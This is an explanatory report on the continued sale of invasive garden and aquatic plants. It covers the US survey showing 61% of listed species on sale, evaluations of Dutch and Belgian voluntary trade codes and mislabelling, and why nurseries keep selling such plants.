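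The trade returned to the subject about a dozen years after the workshop, when Craig Regelbrugge gave a talk on behalf of the American Horticulture Association. In the abstract, *Horticultural Invasives Prevention*, he promises to reflect on "lessons learned and progress made" and on newer work to prevent invasions. He doesn't describe the lessons there or say how many nurseries had adopted the code.

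The organisers hoped that a majority of the country's horticultural firms would take part by about 2017. Researchers would need a national count of participants to tell whether the organisers came close, and store visits like those in California to check compliance.

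## Are known invasive plants still on sale in the United States?

Most known invasive plants were still on sale when ecologists last checked nationally, in searches that ended in December 2019. For *Invaders for sale*, Beaury, Patrick and Bradley (2021) searched for 1,285 listed plants and found 778 (61%) for sale somewhere in the 48 contiguous states. Half of the species that governments regulate were on sale, including 20 that federal law forbids anyone to grow or sell.

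### How the survey worked

The team built its list from the federal noxious weed list, state lists of invasive plants and of noxious weeds and seeds, and the Invasive Plant Atlas, a website that also includes unregulated plants. It left out nonvascular plants such as mosses, entries that named only a genus, and species invasive only in Hawaii or Alaska, unless these were federal noxious weeds.

One listing was enough to include a plant, so the list is very broad. It includes glossy buckthorn (*Frangula alnus*), a shrub that ten states regulated, as well as Japanese maple and panicled hydrangea, which no state regulated. People have seen the maple and hydrangea growing outside cultivation in the Northeast, but Beaury and colleagues suggest that both could be low priorities. Common sunflower is on the list because Iowa regulates it, although it is native to North America. The 61% therefore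 doesn't mean that most of the country's worst invaders are in garden centres.

The team searched for each species once between August 2017 and December 2019. They typed its scientific and common names into Google with phrases such as "seeds for sale" and read the first three pages of results. They counted an offer only if the seller was in the contiguous states and gave the plant's full scientific name. They also searched Plant Information Online, a University of Minnesota database of retail and wholesale nursery catalogues. A species counted as on sale if at least one vendor offered it.

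The study found 1,330 vendors across all 48 contiguous states, and more than 15,000 offers. Most of the vendors (1,081) were nurseries, and the other 249 appeared to sell only online. Among regulated plants, Chinese silvergrass had the most vendors, with 140. Butterfly bush and Japanese barberry had 109 each.

Cogongrass was the most worrying federal noxious weed on sale, with 33 vendors in 17 states. Many sold 'Red Baron' or 'Rubra', the supposedly sterile cultivar, which some states exempt. Only two other federal noxious weeds had more than five vendors.

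### Does regulation take plants off sale?

The table shows the share of each group of plants that was on sale. The figures for plants that only states regulate, and for plants not known to have arrived through the trade, were calculated by subtraction using the paper's other counts.

| Group of listed plants | Species searched | On sale somewhere | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,285 | 778 | 61% |
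| Unregulated | 597 | 435 | 73% |
| Regulated | 688 | 343 | 50% |
| Regulated: federal noxious weeds | 98 | 20 | 20% |
| Regulated: by states only | 590 | 323 | 55% |
| Introduced through the plant trade | 434 | 360 | 83% |
| Not known to have arrived that way | 851 | 418 | 49% |

The share on sale was 23 percentage points lower for regulated species than for unregulated ones. Laws may explain part of this gap, but the two groups also contain different kinds of plants. Some state lists focus on farm weeds, which gardeners have little reason to buy, and some invasive plants remain unregulated because nurseries earn a lot from them.

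These differences could produce the whole gap even if laws had no effect. Suppose the unregulated list contained only garden plants, and 73% of garden plants were on sale whether or not a state regulated them. If 32% of the regulated species were farm weeds that nobody sold, the share of regulated species on sale would be 73% of the remaining 68%, or about 50%.

The comparison could also hide a real effect. A species counted as on sale if one vendor in any state offered it, so a ban that ended all sales in Connecticut would not change the national figure if a nursery in Georgia still sold the plant. These biases run in opposite directions, and the national percentages can't show which is larger.

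A plant counted as "regulated" in a state may still be legal to sell there. Beaury and colleagues count Japanese barberry as regulated in Connecticut and report it on sale there. But the state's ban on selling the shrub doesn't take effect until 2028, so the Connecticut nurseries in the survey were not breaking it.

Species that more states regulated tended to have fewer vendors. Bans may have deterred vendors, but states may also find it easier to regulate a plant that few nurseries sell. Florida's growers similarly agreed to give up mostly plants of little economic value. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to count vendors before and after a ban, or compare the same species in states with and without one.

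The unregulated plants matter most for judging voluntary codes, since no law stops nurseries from selling them. Almost three quarters were still on sale more than 15 years after the St. Louis code came out. That is discouraging, but it doesn't measure compliance with the code, which covers only species agreed on in each region. Some vendors may also have sold plants that are harmless where their customers live.

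### Sales across state borders

About 93% of the 5,539 offers of regulated plants came from vendors in states that did not regulate the plant offered. Beaury and colleagues infer that regulation reduces sales within a state. Beaury said in a UMass Amherst press release that states are "generally doing a good job" of limiting sales of their own regulated plants.

The 93% is weak evidence for this, because most plants are legal in most places. For example, only Connecticut regulated Chinese silvergrass. If vendors were spread evenly over the 48 states and Connecticut's vendors ignored the rule completely, 98% of the silvergrass offers would still come from other states.

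Massachusetts provides better evidence. The state prohibits the sale of 135 plants, including all their cultivars and hybrids. *Invasives for Sale*, a trade magazine article by Beaury, Patrick and Bradley, reports that 65 of these were on sale somewhere in the country but only three within the state. The team couldn't find the other 70 on sale anywhere, so the ban can have had little effect on them. Comparing the same 65 species inside and outside the state avoids much of the problem with the national percentages.

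A rough calculation suggests that chance alone would have put more than three of the 65 species on sale in Massachusetts. Regulated species that were on sale had an average of 16 offers each. If each offer were equally likely to come from any of the 48 states, a species with 16 offers would have a 29% chance of being on sale in Massachusetts, and about 19 of the 65 species should have been on sale there. The true expected number is lower, because a few popular plants account for many of the offers, but it is unlikely to be as low as three. This doesn't prove that the law made the difference, since Massachusetts nurseries may never have sold some of these plants.

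Other states did less well. The team found 382 offers of 146 species in states that regulated them, from 232 vendors in 34 states. Wisconsin, Ohio and Oregon had the most. Some of these sales may have been lawful, as the barberry sales in Connecticut were. Regulators in Massachusetts have since followed up with the nurseries selling prohibited plants there.

A state can regulate its own nurseries but not those across the border. Beaury and colleagues often found plants prohibited in Massachusetts being sold legally in neighbouring states. Nationally, they counted 856 offers of 221 species in states next to one that regulated the plant. This happened in every contiguous state except North Dakota. Gardeners can drive these plants across the border, and birds can later carry their seeds over it.

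State rules were patchy. Vendors offered glossy buckthorn, for example, in six of the ten states that regulated it, and in neighbouring states. It had far fewer vendors than barberry, so withdrawing it everywhere would cost the trade less. Beaury and colleagues therefore treat it as a top priority for action, along with yellow iris and Tatarian honeysuckle, which were each regulated in 12 states. They recommend regional lists of prohibited plants, which would close some of the gaps between states' rules and help growers know what they may sell.

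### What a listing proves

A listing proves that a business advertised a plant under a particular name, but not that the plant was in stock, because a web page can stay up long after the last pot has sold. It also doesn't show how many plants were sold. The survey counted a species offered by one nursery as on sale, just as it did a grass with 140 vendors.

Beaury and colleagues use the number of vendors as a rough measure of a plant's market value. This is a reasonable way to separate rarely sold plants from widely sold ones, but it gives a large wholesaler the same weight as a one-person nursery.

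The name on a listing may also be wrong or vague. EPPO's *Internet trade of invasive alien plants in Australia* (2023) notes that sellers offer invasive plants online under both correct and mistaken names. The New Daily's *‘Detrimental effect’: Invasive plants are a booming business online* (2023) reports that some Australian sellers labelled their plants only "lily" or "cactus". The American team required a full scientific name, so they missed any invasive plants sold through vague advertisements like these.

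These errors matter most for species with only one vendor, which may not have been on sale at all. A species with dozens of vendors was almost certainly on sale, even if several listings were out of date or misnamed. The survey could also have missed plants that were on sale, because the team read only three pages of Google results and the catalogue database had no information on 125 of the species. The 61% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

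Nurseries described the plant as a problem in only 4% of their offers that the team found through Google, and mentioned in 16% that they would not ship it to certain states. From January 2027, the Code of Virginia's *Invasive plants sold by retail establishments; signage requirements* (2025) will require retailers to post a conspicuous sign near any invasive plant they sell for outdoor use.

### Online marketplaces

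eBay offered 281 of the listed species, more than any other vendor in the American survey. Amazon and Etsy were also common outlets. Many of the sellers on these sites were individuals who posted short-lived offers, which regulators may struggle to find. Such a seller can legally grow a plant at home and then post it to a state where it is banned or invasive.

*How the online trade in plants is causing biological invasions* (Rüegg, 2015), an article by an editor at the Swiss university ETH, reports that people trade hundreds of plant species on auction sites every day, many of them listed as invasive. With so many short-lived offers, a survey that searches once for each species will miss many of them. Checking the same sites daily would give a better idea of the range of plants on offer, but wouldn't show how many reached buyers.

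Strict national rules don't necessarily keep invasive plants off these sites. Australia assesses the risk of new plants before admitting them, yet EPPO cites evidence that banned species were still on sale on popular Australian platforms. The most commonly offered plants there included prickly pear, English ivy and aquatic weeds such as water hyacinth, according to The New Daily.

Japanese climbing fern (*Lygodium japonicum*) is in the most serious category on the invasive plant lists of both Georgia and Florida. People can still buy it freely online, according to *The Remarkable Increase in the Invasive Autumn Fern, Dryopteris erythrosora*, a 2025 paper on another ornamental fern spreading in eastern North America.

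Some online sellers may break the rules because they don't know them. In August 2026, the Great Lakes Commission's *GLC and National Sea Grant Law Center launch new database* (2026) announced AquaSale, a database where buyers and sellers can look up the state and federal rules on aquatic plants and animals in all 50 states. It could help sellers who want to obey the law, but it doesn't cover barberry, buckthorn or other land plants.

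### How close are sales to existing invasions?

A nursery in Maine that sells a plant invasive only in Florida may do little harm. *Horticulture Could Facilitate Invasive Plant Range Infilling and Range Expansion with Climate* (Beaury, Allen and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the locations of 672 nurseries with the places where the 89 invasive plants they sold had already spread.

About half of the species were on sale within 21 kilometres of a recorded invasion. The exact count was 49 of 89, according to *Horticulture’s Weedy Introductions in a Changing Climate*, an Awkward Botany blog post on the study. The researchers chose 21 kilometres because they estimated it was the median distance people travelled to buy landscaping plants, based on the locations of customers who had reviewed nurseries online. The distances between nurseries and invasions ranged from less than one kilometre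 to 4,000, according to Beaury in *Ornamental invaders are too close for comfort*.

The 21-kilometre result shows that customers could easily be planting these species close to wild populations. It doesn't prove that the nursery's plants started or added to the invasion, because nurseries open where people live, and people are also more likely to notice and record wild plants near towns.

The team also modeled where each species could invade. In today's climate, 73 of the 89 species (82%) were sold by at least one nursery inside that range. Sales may matter more in suitable areas that a plant hasn't yet reached than near an established invasion, because they could start the first wild population in those areas.

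Twenty-five of the species (28%) were on sale at at least one nursery in an area that is too cold or otherwise unsuitable now but could become suitable with 2°C of warming. UMass Amherst's *Study Finds Plant Nurseries are Exacerbating the Climate-driven Spread* highlights four ornamentals at high risk of spreading through horticulture: the silk tree (*Albizia julibrissin*), Callery pear, common fig and wild carrot. Beaury also names tree of heaven as likely to expand quickly as the climate changes.

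The headline of that press release misstates the result by attributing climate-driven spread to 80% of invasive species. The figure of about 80% refers to the 73 species that nurseries sell in places already suitable for invasion. Only the 25 species relate to areas that warming would make suitable. A species counts toward either total if a single nursery sells it, and neither total measures how many plants have escaped.

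A companion study of 144 invasive plants in the eastern United States projected that, with warming, 62% of the species now abundant there would lose some of the habitat that supports large populations. It also projected that most of the plants would shift their ranges to the north-east, by an average of 213 kilometres, so nurseries in the Northeast need to watch for plants that are a problem further south. The researchers have published a list of 24 commonly sold plants that will become a greater risk there, including butterfly bush and English ivy, along with native alternatives.

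### Has anything changed since 2019?

No repeat of the national survey appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. The 61% figure comes from a 2021 paper based on searches that ended in 2019, so it can't show whether sales of invasive plants have since risen or fallen. There was no comparable national count before it.

Beaury's CV of July 2026 lists a newer paper, in review, called *Expanding e-commerce and increasing caution in the ornamental trade of invasive plants* (Beaury 2026). The title suggests that online sales are growing while some sellers are becoming more careful, but it doesn't show how large either change has been.

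California's store surveys showed a decline until 2021, but they cover only a short list of plants in a state with an active programme. Volunteers in Virginia visited 86 garden centres between May and September 2025 and found 49 of the 55 invasive species they were looking for, according to the Virginia Invasive Plant Coalition's *Statewide Survey Finds Invasive Plants Still Sold Widely in Virginia* (2026). They found an average of six per garden centre and as many as 19 in one. Butterfly bush, English ivy and nandina were the most common.

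The Virginia survey gives good evidence that these plants were on store shelves, which the national survey couldn't establish. The Virginia percentages are less useful. The 49 species found are 89% of 55, but 48% of the 103 species on the state's invasive plant list, a total given in Blue Ridge PRISM's *Help us survey Virginia garden centers for invasive plants*. Volunteers filled in a form when they saw an invasive plant, so visits that found none may be missing from the average. The organisers planned a second round from May to September 2026, which could begin to show a trend for Virginia if volunteers visit similar stores.

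Changes in state law would also complicate a repeat of the national survey. The Michigan Department of Agriculture and Rural Development (2026) reports that the state's agriculture commission voted in May 2026 to add six species to its lists of prohibited and restricted plants. Sales of Japanese barberry, Callery pear and glossy buckthorn, including supposedly sterile cultivars, must stop there by January 2028, according to Michigan State University's *Michigan expands invasive plant list*. A new survey could find a different share of regulated plants on sale simply because states had added popular garden plants to their lists. To measure a real change, researchers would need to search for the same 1,285 species and keep them in their original groups.

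## What happened when European codes were measured?

Seven invasive water plants almost disappeared from Dutch shops after the trade signed a voluntary agreement in 2010. This is the strongest evidence so far that a code can take plants off sale. Belgium's code became well known among nurseries, but nine years later some garden centres were still selling listed plants, under wrong or outdated names. The main figure for Britain shows only how many retailers had heard of the code.

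### The Dutch agreement on water plants

The Dutch government, the country's water boards and the plant trade negotiated for three years before they signed the agreement on 23 February 2010. According to EPPO's *A New Code of conduct on aquatic plants in the Netherlands* (2010), the signatories included both bodies that had to cope with water plants growing out of control and businesses that sold them.

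The *Convenant waterplanten*, as printed in the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2010), lists the parties. The agriculture minister signed, and the Union of Water Boards signed for all the regional boards. Two growers' associations and the pet trade's association signed for their members, and the garden-centre association also signed. Five firms, including Aquaflora and De Plomp, joined in their own names.

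From 1 January 2011, the businesses were to stop selling seven plants in the Netherlands: *Crassula helmsii*, floating pennywort, parrot's feather (*Myriophyllum aquaticum*), variable-leaf watermilfoil (*M. heterophyllum*), hydrilla and two species of water primrose (*Ludwigia*). They could keep selling seven others on a watch list, including water hyacinth and the floating fern giant salvinia (*Salvinia molesta*), if they gave advice on use and disposal. EPPO's account of the signing lists only six plants to withdraw and includes variable-leaf watermilfoil among those needing advice, but later evaluations list it as withdrawn.

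The Council of Europe's template allowed businesses to give advice about a plant instead of withdrawing it, but the Dutch negotiators accepted this option only for plants on the watch list. Labels on these plants had to warn buyers that they could spread into open water and threaten native species there. Businesses also had to use correct scientific names as far as possible, which proved difficult.

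The signatories also accepted outside checks, which neither the template nor the St. Louis code requires. Every year, the government's plant protection service would visit businesses to check whether they were following the agreement, and its report would be the basis for an annual evaluation. The trade associations agreed to encourage their members to comply.

### What inspectors found in Dutch shops

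*Evaluating stakeholder awareness and involvement in risk prevention of aquatic invasive plant species* (Verbrugge, Leuven and colleagues, 2014) compared the results of these checks before and after the withdrawal date. Inspectors visited 133 addresses that sold water plants in 2010, 107 in 2011 and 76 in 2012. They found 0.72 batches of the seven withdrawn plants per store in 2010 and 0.03 in 2011 and 2012, a fall of about 96%.

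Those rates work out to roughly 96 batches in 2010 and five or six in the next two years combined. At the 2010 rate, the 183 later visits would have turned up about 130. Verbrugge and colleagues did not test the difference statistically, but chance cannot plausibly explain so large a drop, even if a few large shops held many of the batches in 2010.

The agreement's share of the fall is harder to determine. The Netherlands banned floating pennywort in 2010, so the law accounts for some of the fall, and the combined figure does not separate pennywort from the other six plants. The researchers also did not count the same plants in a country without a code for comparison. However, firms had been discussing these plants since about 2007 and may have dropped some before the first count, so the figures may understate the change. The timing also fits the agreement well, because the plants disappeared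 from shops just after the date the trade had promised to withdraw them.

Like other shop surveys, the inspections covered what was on offer, not what was sold, and they ended two years after the signing.

### The plants that stayed on sale

The watch list was much less successful. Van den Neucker and Scheers (2022), in *Mislabelling may explain why some prohibited invasive aquatic plants are still being sold in Belgium*, summarise the Dutch findings that several watch-list plants remained widely available and that sellers often gave them the wrong name, which can make a warning label of little use.

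The contrast between the two lists is informative because both applied to the same trade, under the same agreement, with the same inspectors. A head office can withdraw a plant simply by cancelling an order, but labelling depends on staff in every shop knowing which plants need a warning. In a survey by Verbrugge and colleagues, retail professionals said the main obstacles to taking part were limited information and sales staff's poor knowledge of the species lists. The watched plants may also have been more popular with customers, which would have made them harder to control under any rule.

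The partners also complained that they met too rarely and received too little guidance. The agreement had taken three years to negotiate, but nobody had fully organised the regular work needed to keep it going.

The agreement also relied on customers to handle the plants still on sale responsibly. Shops displayed flyers and posters, and labels carried a warning logo. Verbrugge and colleagues interviewed aquarium keepers and water gardeners, and 2–3% said they had deliberately put non-native water plants into open water. The true share is probably higher, since people may not admit to this. Even a small share matters, because plants released on purpose establish more often than escapes do. According to Van den Neucker and Scheers, the public campaigns had limited success, so better-informed customers contributed little to the fall in sales of the withdrawn plants.

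The Dutch authorities treated the lists as open to renegotiation. EPPO's *Update on the Code of conduct on invasive alien aquatic plants* (2013) reports that researchers assessed three more species in trade, *Lagarosiphon major*, *Mimulus guttatus* and *Vallisneria spiralis*, as a basis for talks with nurseries. Belgium's code already covered the first two. A short list has to grow as the trade brings in new plants, and nurseries have to be persuaded to accept each addition.

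Giant salvinia stayed on a watch list, and the European Union has since banned its sale. No Dutch business now trades it under its proper name. But after Spanish authorities complained about online offers, Dutch inspectors visited producers and traders and found some selling it under other names. Others were selling *Salvinia minima*, a legal species, with the wrong label. The inspectors had the giant salvinia withdrawn from sale, and one production site destroyed 500,000 plants, according to EPPO's *Inspections for regulated aquatic plants in the Netherlands* (2023).

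A single nursery can hold more plants than inspectors would see in years of visiting garden centres, so inspectors who survey shops also need to check the growers who supply them.

No comparable count of the seven withdrawn plants appears to exist for any year after 2012. Sales still worry politicians. In written questions, members of the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the government how far garden centres and webshops contribute to the spread of potentially invasive water plants.

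### Belgium's list of 28

Belgium's code covers a much wider trade, including land plants as well as water plants, and anyone from a grower to a town parks department can sign it. Van den Neucker and Scheers date it to 2009, but the round-table talks that produced it ran from November 2010 to May 2011, and the text is from September 2011.

*The Code of Conduct on invasive plants in Belgium* (Halford, Mathys and colleagues, 2011) lists 28 plants (20 land plants and eight water plants) that signatories must stop selling and planting. Signatories may use up existing stock "as quick as possible" but may not order more. They also agree to promote alternatives, tell customers about invasive plants and report any new plant they see spreading. The list includes synonyms and cultivars, so a shop cannot sell a variety of a listed plant instead.

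Everyone in the talks approved the 28 species, but reaching agreement meant leaving others out. The trade would not accept any plant of high economic importance, according to EPPO's *Belgium* (2011). Growers were reluctant to list species that invade only a few special habitats, because they hardly saw such plants as harmful. An earlier plan had three levels of commitment, the highest covering all 57 of Belgium's invasive garden plants. The published code kept the 28 and required only warnings for the other 29, which include butterfly bush, cherry laurel, *Rosa rugosa* and *Rhododendron ponticum*.

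Still, the list was more ambitious than the share of 28 out of 57 suggests, because it included around 70% of the species on the national black list, which holds the most harmful ones. As in Florida, though, it left out the most valuable plants, which seems typical of lists that a trade agrees to by negotiation.

The code's weak point was checking compliance. Its article on monitoring makes each signatory responsible for keeping its own commitment. A business can resign at any time, but must then stop using the code's logo and posters. Anyone wanting to know whether signatories had dropped the 28 plants would have had to visit the businesses.

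### Who heard of the codes

AlterIAS, the project behind the Belgian code, had a budget of about €1 million for 2010 to 2013, mostly for publicity. EPPO reports that the organisers planned to spend about €315,600 of this on preparing, launching and promoting the code. *The Code of Conduct on Invasive Alien Plants in Belgium* (Halford, 2013) reports that after two years the code had 975 signatories: 481 horticulture professionals, 442 gardeners and 52 organisations.

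Only 236 of the 975 signatories were nurseries or other plant sellers. Another 148 were municipalities and provinces, whose promises affect parks and road verges but not what garden centres stock. Halford estimates that 10% to 30% of the nursery professionals in trade federations had joined.

The project also surveyed its target groups before the campaign (634 respondents in 2010) and after it (641 in 2013). The table shows the share of each group who said they had heard of the code.

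| Group | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurseries | 10% | 56% |
| Managers of public green space | 13% | 73% |
| Landscape architects and garden contractors | 15% | 69% |
| Amateur gardeners | 7% | 24% |

In 2010, one nursery in ten claimed to know the Belgian code, although it did not yet exist. Some respondents may have meant the European code or the talks then starting, and others may have said yes out of politeness. The figure for 2013 is therefore probably somewhat too high as well, but a rise of 46 percentage points is far too large to dismiss. The share of nurseries that correctly understood the term "invasive alien plant" also rose, from 60% to 80%.

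Britain's code had a similar reach. Halford cites a 2009 government study in which 46% of nursery retailers in England knew of the code four years after its launch, and compares this with 7% in the Bay Area for the St. Louis code. The surveys used different questions and samples, so the ten-point difference between Belgium and England may not mean much. But both figures are so far above the American one that the difference is probably real. In Belgium the rise followed a paid campaign, so it seems that spending money on publicity can raise awareness.

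Halford concluded that the Belgian code reduced deliberate introductions, though "for certain species only", meaning the 28 species. His surveys can't support that conclusion, because the project never checked what shops were selling. The 2010 baseline study of the market relied on retailers' catalogues, and the 2013 follow-up measured attitudes. The organisers later said they had lacked the resources for a country-wide survey of the trade.

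### What two researchers found on the shelves

Tom Van den Neucker and Kevin Scheers searched the internet for Belgian garden centres that specialised in water gardening, found 21, and picked 11 at random to visit. They visited five in 2016–17 and ten in 2020, including four of the original five. At each one they listed the pond and waterside plants on sale, photographed the plants and labels, and sometimes bought a plant they could not identify on the spot.

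In 2020 at least one of the ten centres was still selling each of the following:

- four of the 28 plants that the code's signatories had promised to drop: *Crassula helmsii*, *Egeria densa*, *Cyperus eragrostis* (a sedge) and *Erythranthe guttata* (a monkeyflower)
- *Azolla filiculoides*, a floating fern for which the code requires only a warning
- three plants that EU law had by then banned from sale: *Cabomba caroliniana*, *Gunnera tinctoria* and giant salvinia.

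A water-garden centre would never have stocked most of the 28 plants on the list, such as tree of heaven or Japanese knotweed. Van den Neucker and Scheers count eight true water plants on the list and at least three more that suit the edge of a pond. The four plants still available nine years after the code came out make up more than a third of those 11. Nobody has published results from similar visits for the other 17, so it is unknown how well the code worked for land plants.

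The study measures the state of the market, which is what matters for the number of plants reaching ponds. It doesn't show that anyone broke a promise, because Van den Neucker and Scheers did not know whether any of the shops or their suppliers had signed the code, and a business that had not signed was free to sell all four plants.

Three plants on sale in the first survey, in 2016–17, were no longer sold by 2020: water hyacinth, American skunk cabbage (*Lysichiton americanus*) and *Lagarosiphon major*. All three were on the EU's list of banned species, but shops had been allowed to sell off old stock during the first survey. The four plants that only the Belgian code required shops to withdraw were all still on sale. With so few species this is only a hint, but it suggests that by then the law was more effective than the code at removing plants from sale.

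The strongest evidence for the code comes from six plants that were in Belgian catalogues in 2010 but that the researchers did not find on any visit from July 2016 onwards: floating pennywort, parrot's feather, variable-leaf watermilfoil, both water primroses and Himalayan balsam. The EU's first list took effect in August 2016, so the trade seems to have dropped at least some of these plants before the law required it. Van den Neucker and Scheers think the code and the EU regulation may both have contributed.

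The Dutch agreement may also deserve some credit. Five of those six plants were on its list of seven to withdraw. One producer in the Netherlands supplied four of the five Belgian centres in the first survey and nine of the ten in the second. If Dutch growers stopped raising parrot's feather for their own market, Belgian shops would have found it harder to buy, whether or not they had signed anything. *Crassula helmsii* is an exception, since it was also on the Dutch list but still reached Belgian shelves under another name.

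### How a wrong name keeps a plant on sale

Van den Neucker and Scheers (2023), in a correction to their original count, report that 122 of the 285 kinds of plant on sale in the Belgian shops (43%) had labelling errors. Most of the errors were harmless. Sixty-four names were misspelled, 40 were synonyms that botanists no longer use, and 21 were unregistered trade names. Only 13 labels in the original count named the wrong plant.

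The errors were more serious among invasive species. EPPO's *Mislabelling of aquatic plant species in trade* (2022) gives the names shops used for the eight listed plants still on sale.

| Plant | Name on the label | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| *Crassula helmsii* | *Crassula recurva* | Old synonym |
| *Egeria densa* | *Elodea densa* | Old synonym |
| *Azolla filiculoides* | *Azolla caroliniana* | Old synonym |
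| *Cyperus eragrostis* | *Cyperus alternifolius* | Different species |
| *Erythranthe guttata* | *Mimulus luteus* | Different species |
| *Gunnera tinctoria* | *Gunnera manicata* | Different species |
| *Salvinia molesta* | *Salvinia natans* | Different species |
| *Cabomba caroliniana* | *Cabomba* | Species name missing |

A shop manager who compared these labels with the Belgian or EU list would have found almost no matches. Synonyms are the easier problem to solve. Signatories to the Belgian code are supposed to learn the alternative names of invasive plants, and AlterIAS published them on its website, so a careful signatory could have recognised *Crassula recurva*. Names also keep changing. The monkeyflower appears in the code as *Mimulus guttatus*, but botanists have since moved it to another genus.

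A misidentified plant is harder to catch because someone has to examine the plant itself to detect the mistake. Sometimes a look would have been enough. Van den Neucker and Scheers say that the leaves make it fairly easy to tell giant salvinia from *Salvinia natans*, yet every centre that sold giant salvinia misidentified it. Labels for *Cyperus eragrostis* showed a photograph of its distinctive flower head beside the wrong species name. Identifying other plants takes an expert or a genetic test, especially when they are not in flower.

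Van den Neucker and Scheers saw no sign that sellers were deliberately hiding banned plants. They point out that the great majority of mislabelled plants were not on the EU list, so sellers would have gained nothing from the errors. Retailers may also keep an old name because customers know it. Carelessness explains most of the mislabelling, though it's possible that a few sellers found a wrong name convenient.

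Whatever the motive, the labels seem to have affected which plants disappeared from sale. In 2016–17 the shops sold 11 plants that are on the Belgian lists or were on the EU list by 2020. Two of them, water hyacinth and American skunk cabbage, carried their correct names, and neither was on sale by 2020. Eight always carried a wrong or outdated name, and seven of those were still on sale in 2020. One would expect this if shops removed only the plants they recognised.

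Catalogue surveys can also miss plants sold under another name. A researcher who searches catalogues for *Crassula helmsii* won't find plants listed as *Crassula recurva*, and may wrongly record the species as withdrawn from sale. Van den Neucker and Scheers conclude that reading catalogues, the method used for the 2010 Belgian baseline, is not enough to monitor the trade.

A garden centre could stop selling every listed plant and still pass some to customers, because invasive plants also grew in the display trays without being for sale. In 2020, the tiny floating duckweed *Lemna minuta* was in the trays at nine of the ten centres, and *Azolla filiculoides* at six. Both cling to pots that customers lift out of the water. *Lagarosiphon major*, which no shop still sold, was growing in the trays at two centres.

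### What set the Dutch agreement apart

The Belgian list had eight water plants and the Dutch list had seven, with six species on both, so list length seems unlikely to explain the Dutch success with water plants. The length of the full Belgian list may have mattered more to general nurseries, and to a campaign that had to explain 28 plants to everyone from growers to amateur gardeners.

The number of firms is a better explanation, but also only a partial one. Few businesses grow water plants, and several of the main Dutch growers signed the agreement. When growers drop a plant, shops can't order it from them, even if the staff have never heard of the code. Belgium's shops also depended on few growers, but the main supplier was in another country, and the Belgian campaign focused mostly on collecting individual signatures within Belgium. Florida's list, by contrast, had to reach thousands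 of businesses.

The water boards also took part in the Dutch code. They had to deal with the results of bad sales decisions, so they had a reason to keep asking whether the trade was complying. Conservation bodies and governments took part in other codes, but they seldom had such a direct interest in a few plants.

The Netherlands also had annual inspections, so a business that kept selling parrot's feather could expect an official to notice. In Belgium, businesses monitored themselves. An inspector who knows plants can also recognise a mislabelled plant, which a survey of attitudes or catalogues would not reveal. The inspections seem to be the most important difference between the two schemes, because they gave firms a reason to act by the deadline and showed the partners where the agreement was failing.

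The inspections can't be the whole explanation, though, because inspectors also checked the watch-list plants, and those stayed on sale with poor labels. Checking worked when businesses had made a simple promise not to stock a plant at all.

The Dutch may also get too much credit because they were the ones who counted. If officials had visited Belgian shops in 2010 and again in 2013, they might have recorded a steep fall in pennywort and parrot's feather there too. The Belgian visits came five to nine years after the code, when publicity had ended, while the Dutch count stopped after two years. Only a new Dutch survey would show whether the 96% fall lasted.

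Cost is a weak argument against such surveys. Two researchers covered about half of Belgium's specialist water-garden centres, and they argue that monitoring is feasible with limited resources because so few businesses supply the market. Checking the land plants would cost more, since far more nurseries grow and sell them. But if a code has a publicity budget of hundreds of thousands of euros, some of that money could fund visits.

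### Belgium's new codes

In June 2026 Belgium's ornamental plant and pet trades signed new codes of conduct in Brussels. The Institute of Natural Sciences' *Pet and ornamental horticulture sectors take action against invasive species* (2026) calls them a voluntary but concrete commitment. Regional authorities, trade organisations and scientists drew them up. The plant trade will stop selling some invasive species, and public bodies will stop planting them. The trade will also label other risky plants and give advice on them. Its code includes measures on waste and accidental spread, which could help with plants that travel in pots and trays.

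The announcement emphasises a different kind of monitoring from the Dutch inspections. It refers to sightings of newly introduced species, so that authorities can respond quickly, and to data on where established species are spreading. Both help in managing invasions, but neither would show whether a garden centre had kept its promise. The announcement doesn't mention shop visits, published results or any consequence for a business that ignores the code.

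A new publicity campaign accompanies the codes, with slogans such as "Grow smart — Don't let your plants go wild". The organisers expect change to come mainly from better choices by customers and professionals. Belgium's last campaign made its code widely known, but visits to ten garden centres in 2020 found invasive plants still on sale. Repeating those visits at the same centres in a year or two would be a cheap way to find out whether the new code works better.

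## Why do nurseries keep selling invasive plants?

A nursery that stops selling an invasive plant immediately loses the profit from it, while its customers can often buy the same plant elsewhere. The damage from continued sales comes later and falls mostly on other people. Some sellers also don't know that a plant is invasive, though surveys in Switzerland and India suggest that this lack of knowledge is a much bigger factor in some places than in others.

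### What a nursery loses by stopping

Growers and shops profit from selling a garden plant, but whoever manages the land or water it spreads to has to pay for removing it. In the preamble to the Dutch agreement on water plants, printed in the Staatscourant, the signatories acknowledge that clearing these plants costs the water boards a lot of money. A tree or shrub may also take decades to spread, and by then the nursery that sold it may have closed. It is rarely possible to tell which nursery a wild plant came from.

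Competition makes it harder still for one nursery to stop. In a hypothetical example, ten nurseries each sell 100 plants of an invasive shrub a year. When one stops selling it, 80 of its 100 customers buy the shrub from the other nine nurseries and 20 go without.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sales by the nursery that withdraws | 100 | 0 |
| Sales by the other nine | 900 | 980 |
| Total sales | 1,000 | 980 |

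Suppose ten nurseries sell 1,000 plants of an invasive shrub between them, and one nursery stops selling it. That nursery loses 100 sales, but its customers buy 80 of those plants from the other nurseries, so total sales fall by only 2%. If the profit is £5 a plant, the nursery gives up £500 to keep 20 plants out of gardens, or £25 for each one. If all ten nurseries withdraw the shrub and nobody else sells it, they give up £5,000 to keep out 1,000 plants, or £5 for each one. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each nursery does best if the others withdraw the shrub while it keeps selling and picks up their customers.

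A single nursery that stops selling the plant also does very little to protect the countryside. If each planting has a 1 in 200 chance of escaping, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one escape is about 99.3% with either 1,000 plantings or 980.

The example depends heavily on how many customers insist on the invasive shrub. If only 20 went elsewhere to buy it and the other 80 accepted a harmless shrub from the same nursery, its total sales would fall by 8%, and the nursery would lose 20 customers.

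Humair, Kueffer and Siegrist (2014), in *Are Non-Native Plants Perceived to Be More Risky?*, asked Swiss horticultural businesses how far they agreed that customers might buy a risky plant in another store if they stopped selling it. The average was 3.66 on a scale from 1 (no agreement) to 6 (full agreement). Humair and colleagues conclude that the businesses did not seem to fear competition. But the average is slightly above the scale's midpoint, and the answers varied widely, so it seems fairer to say that respondents were divided.

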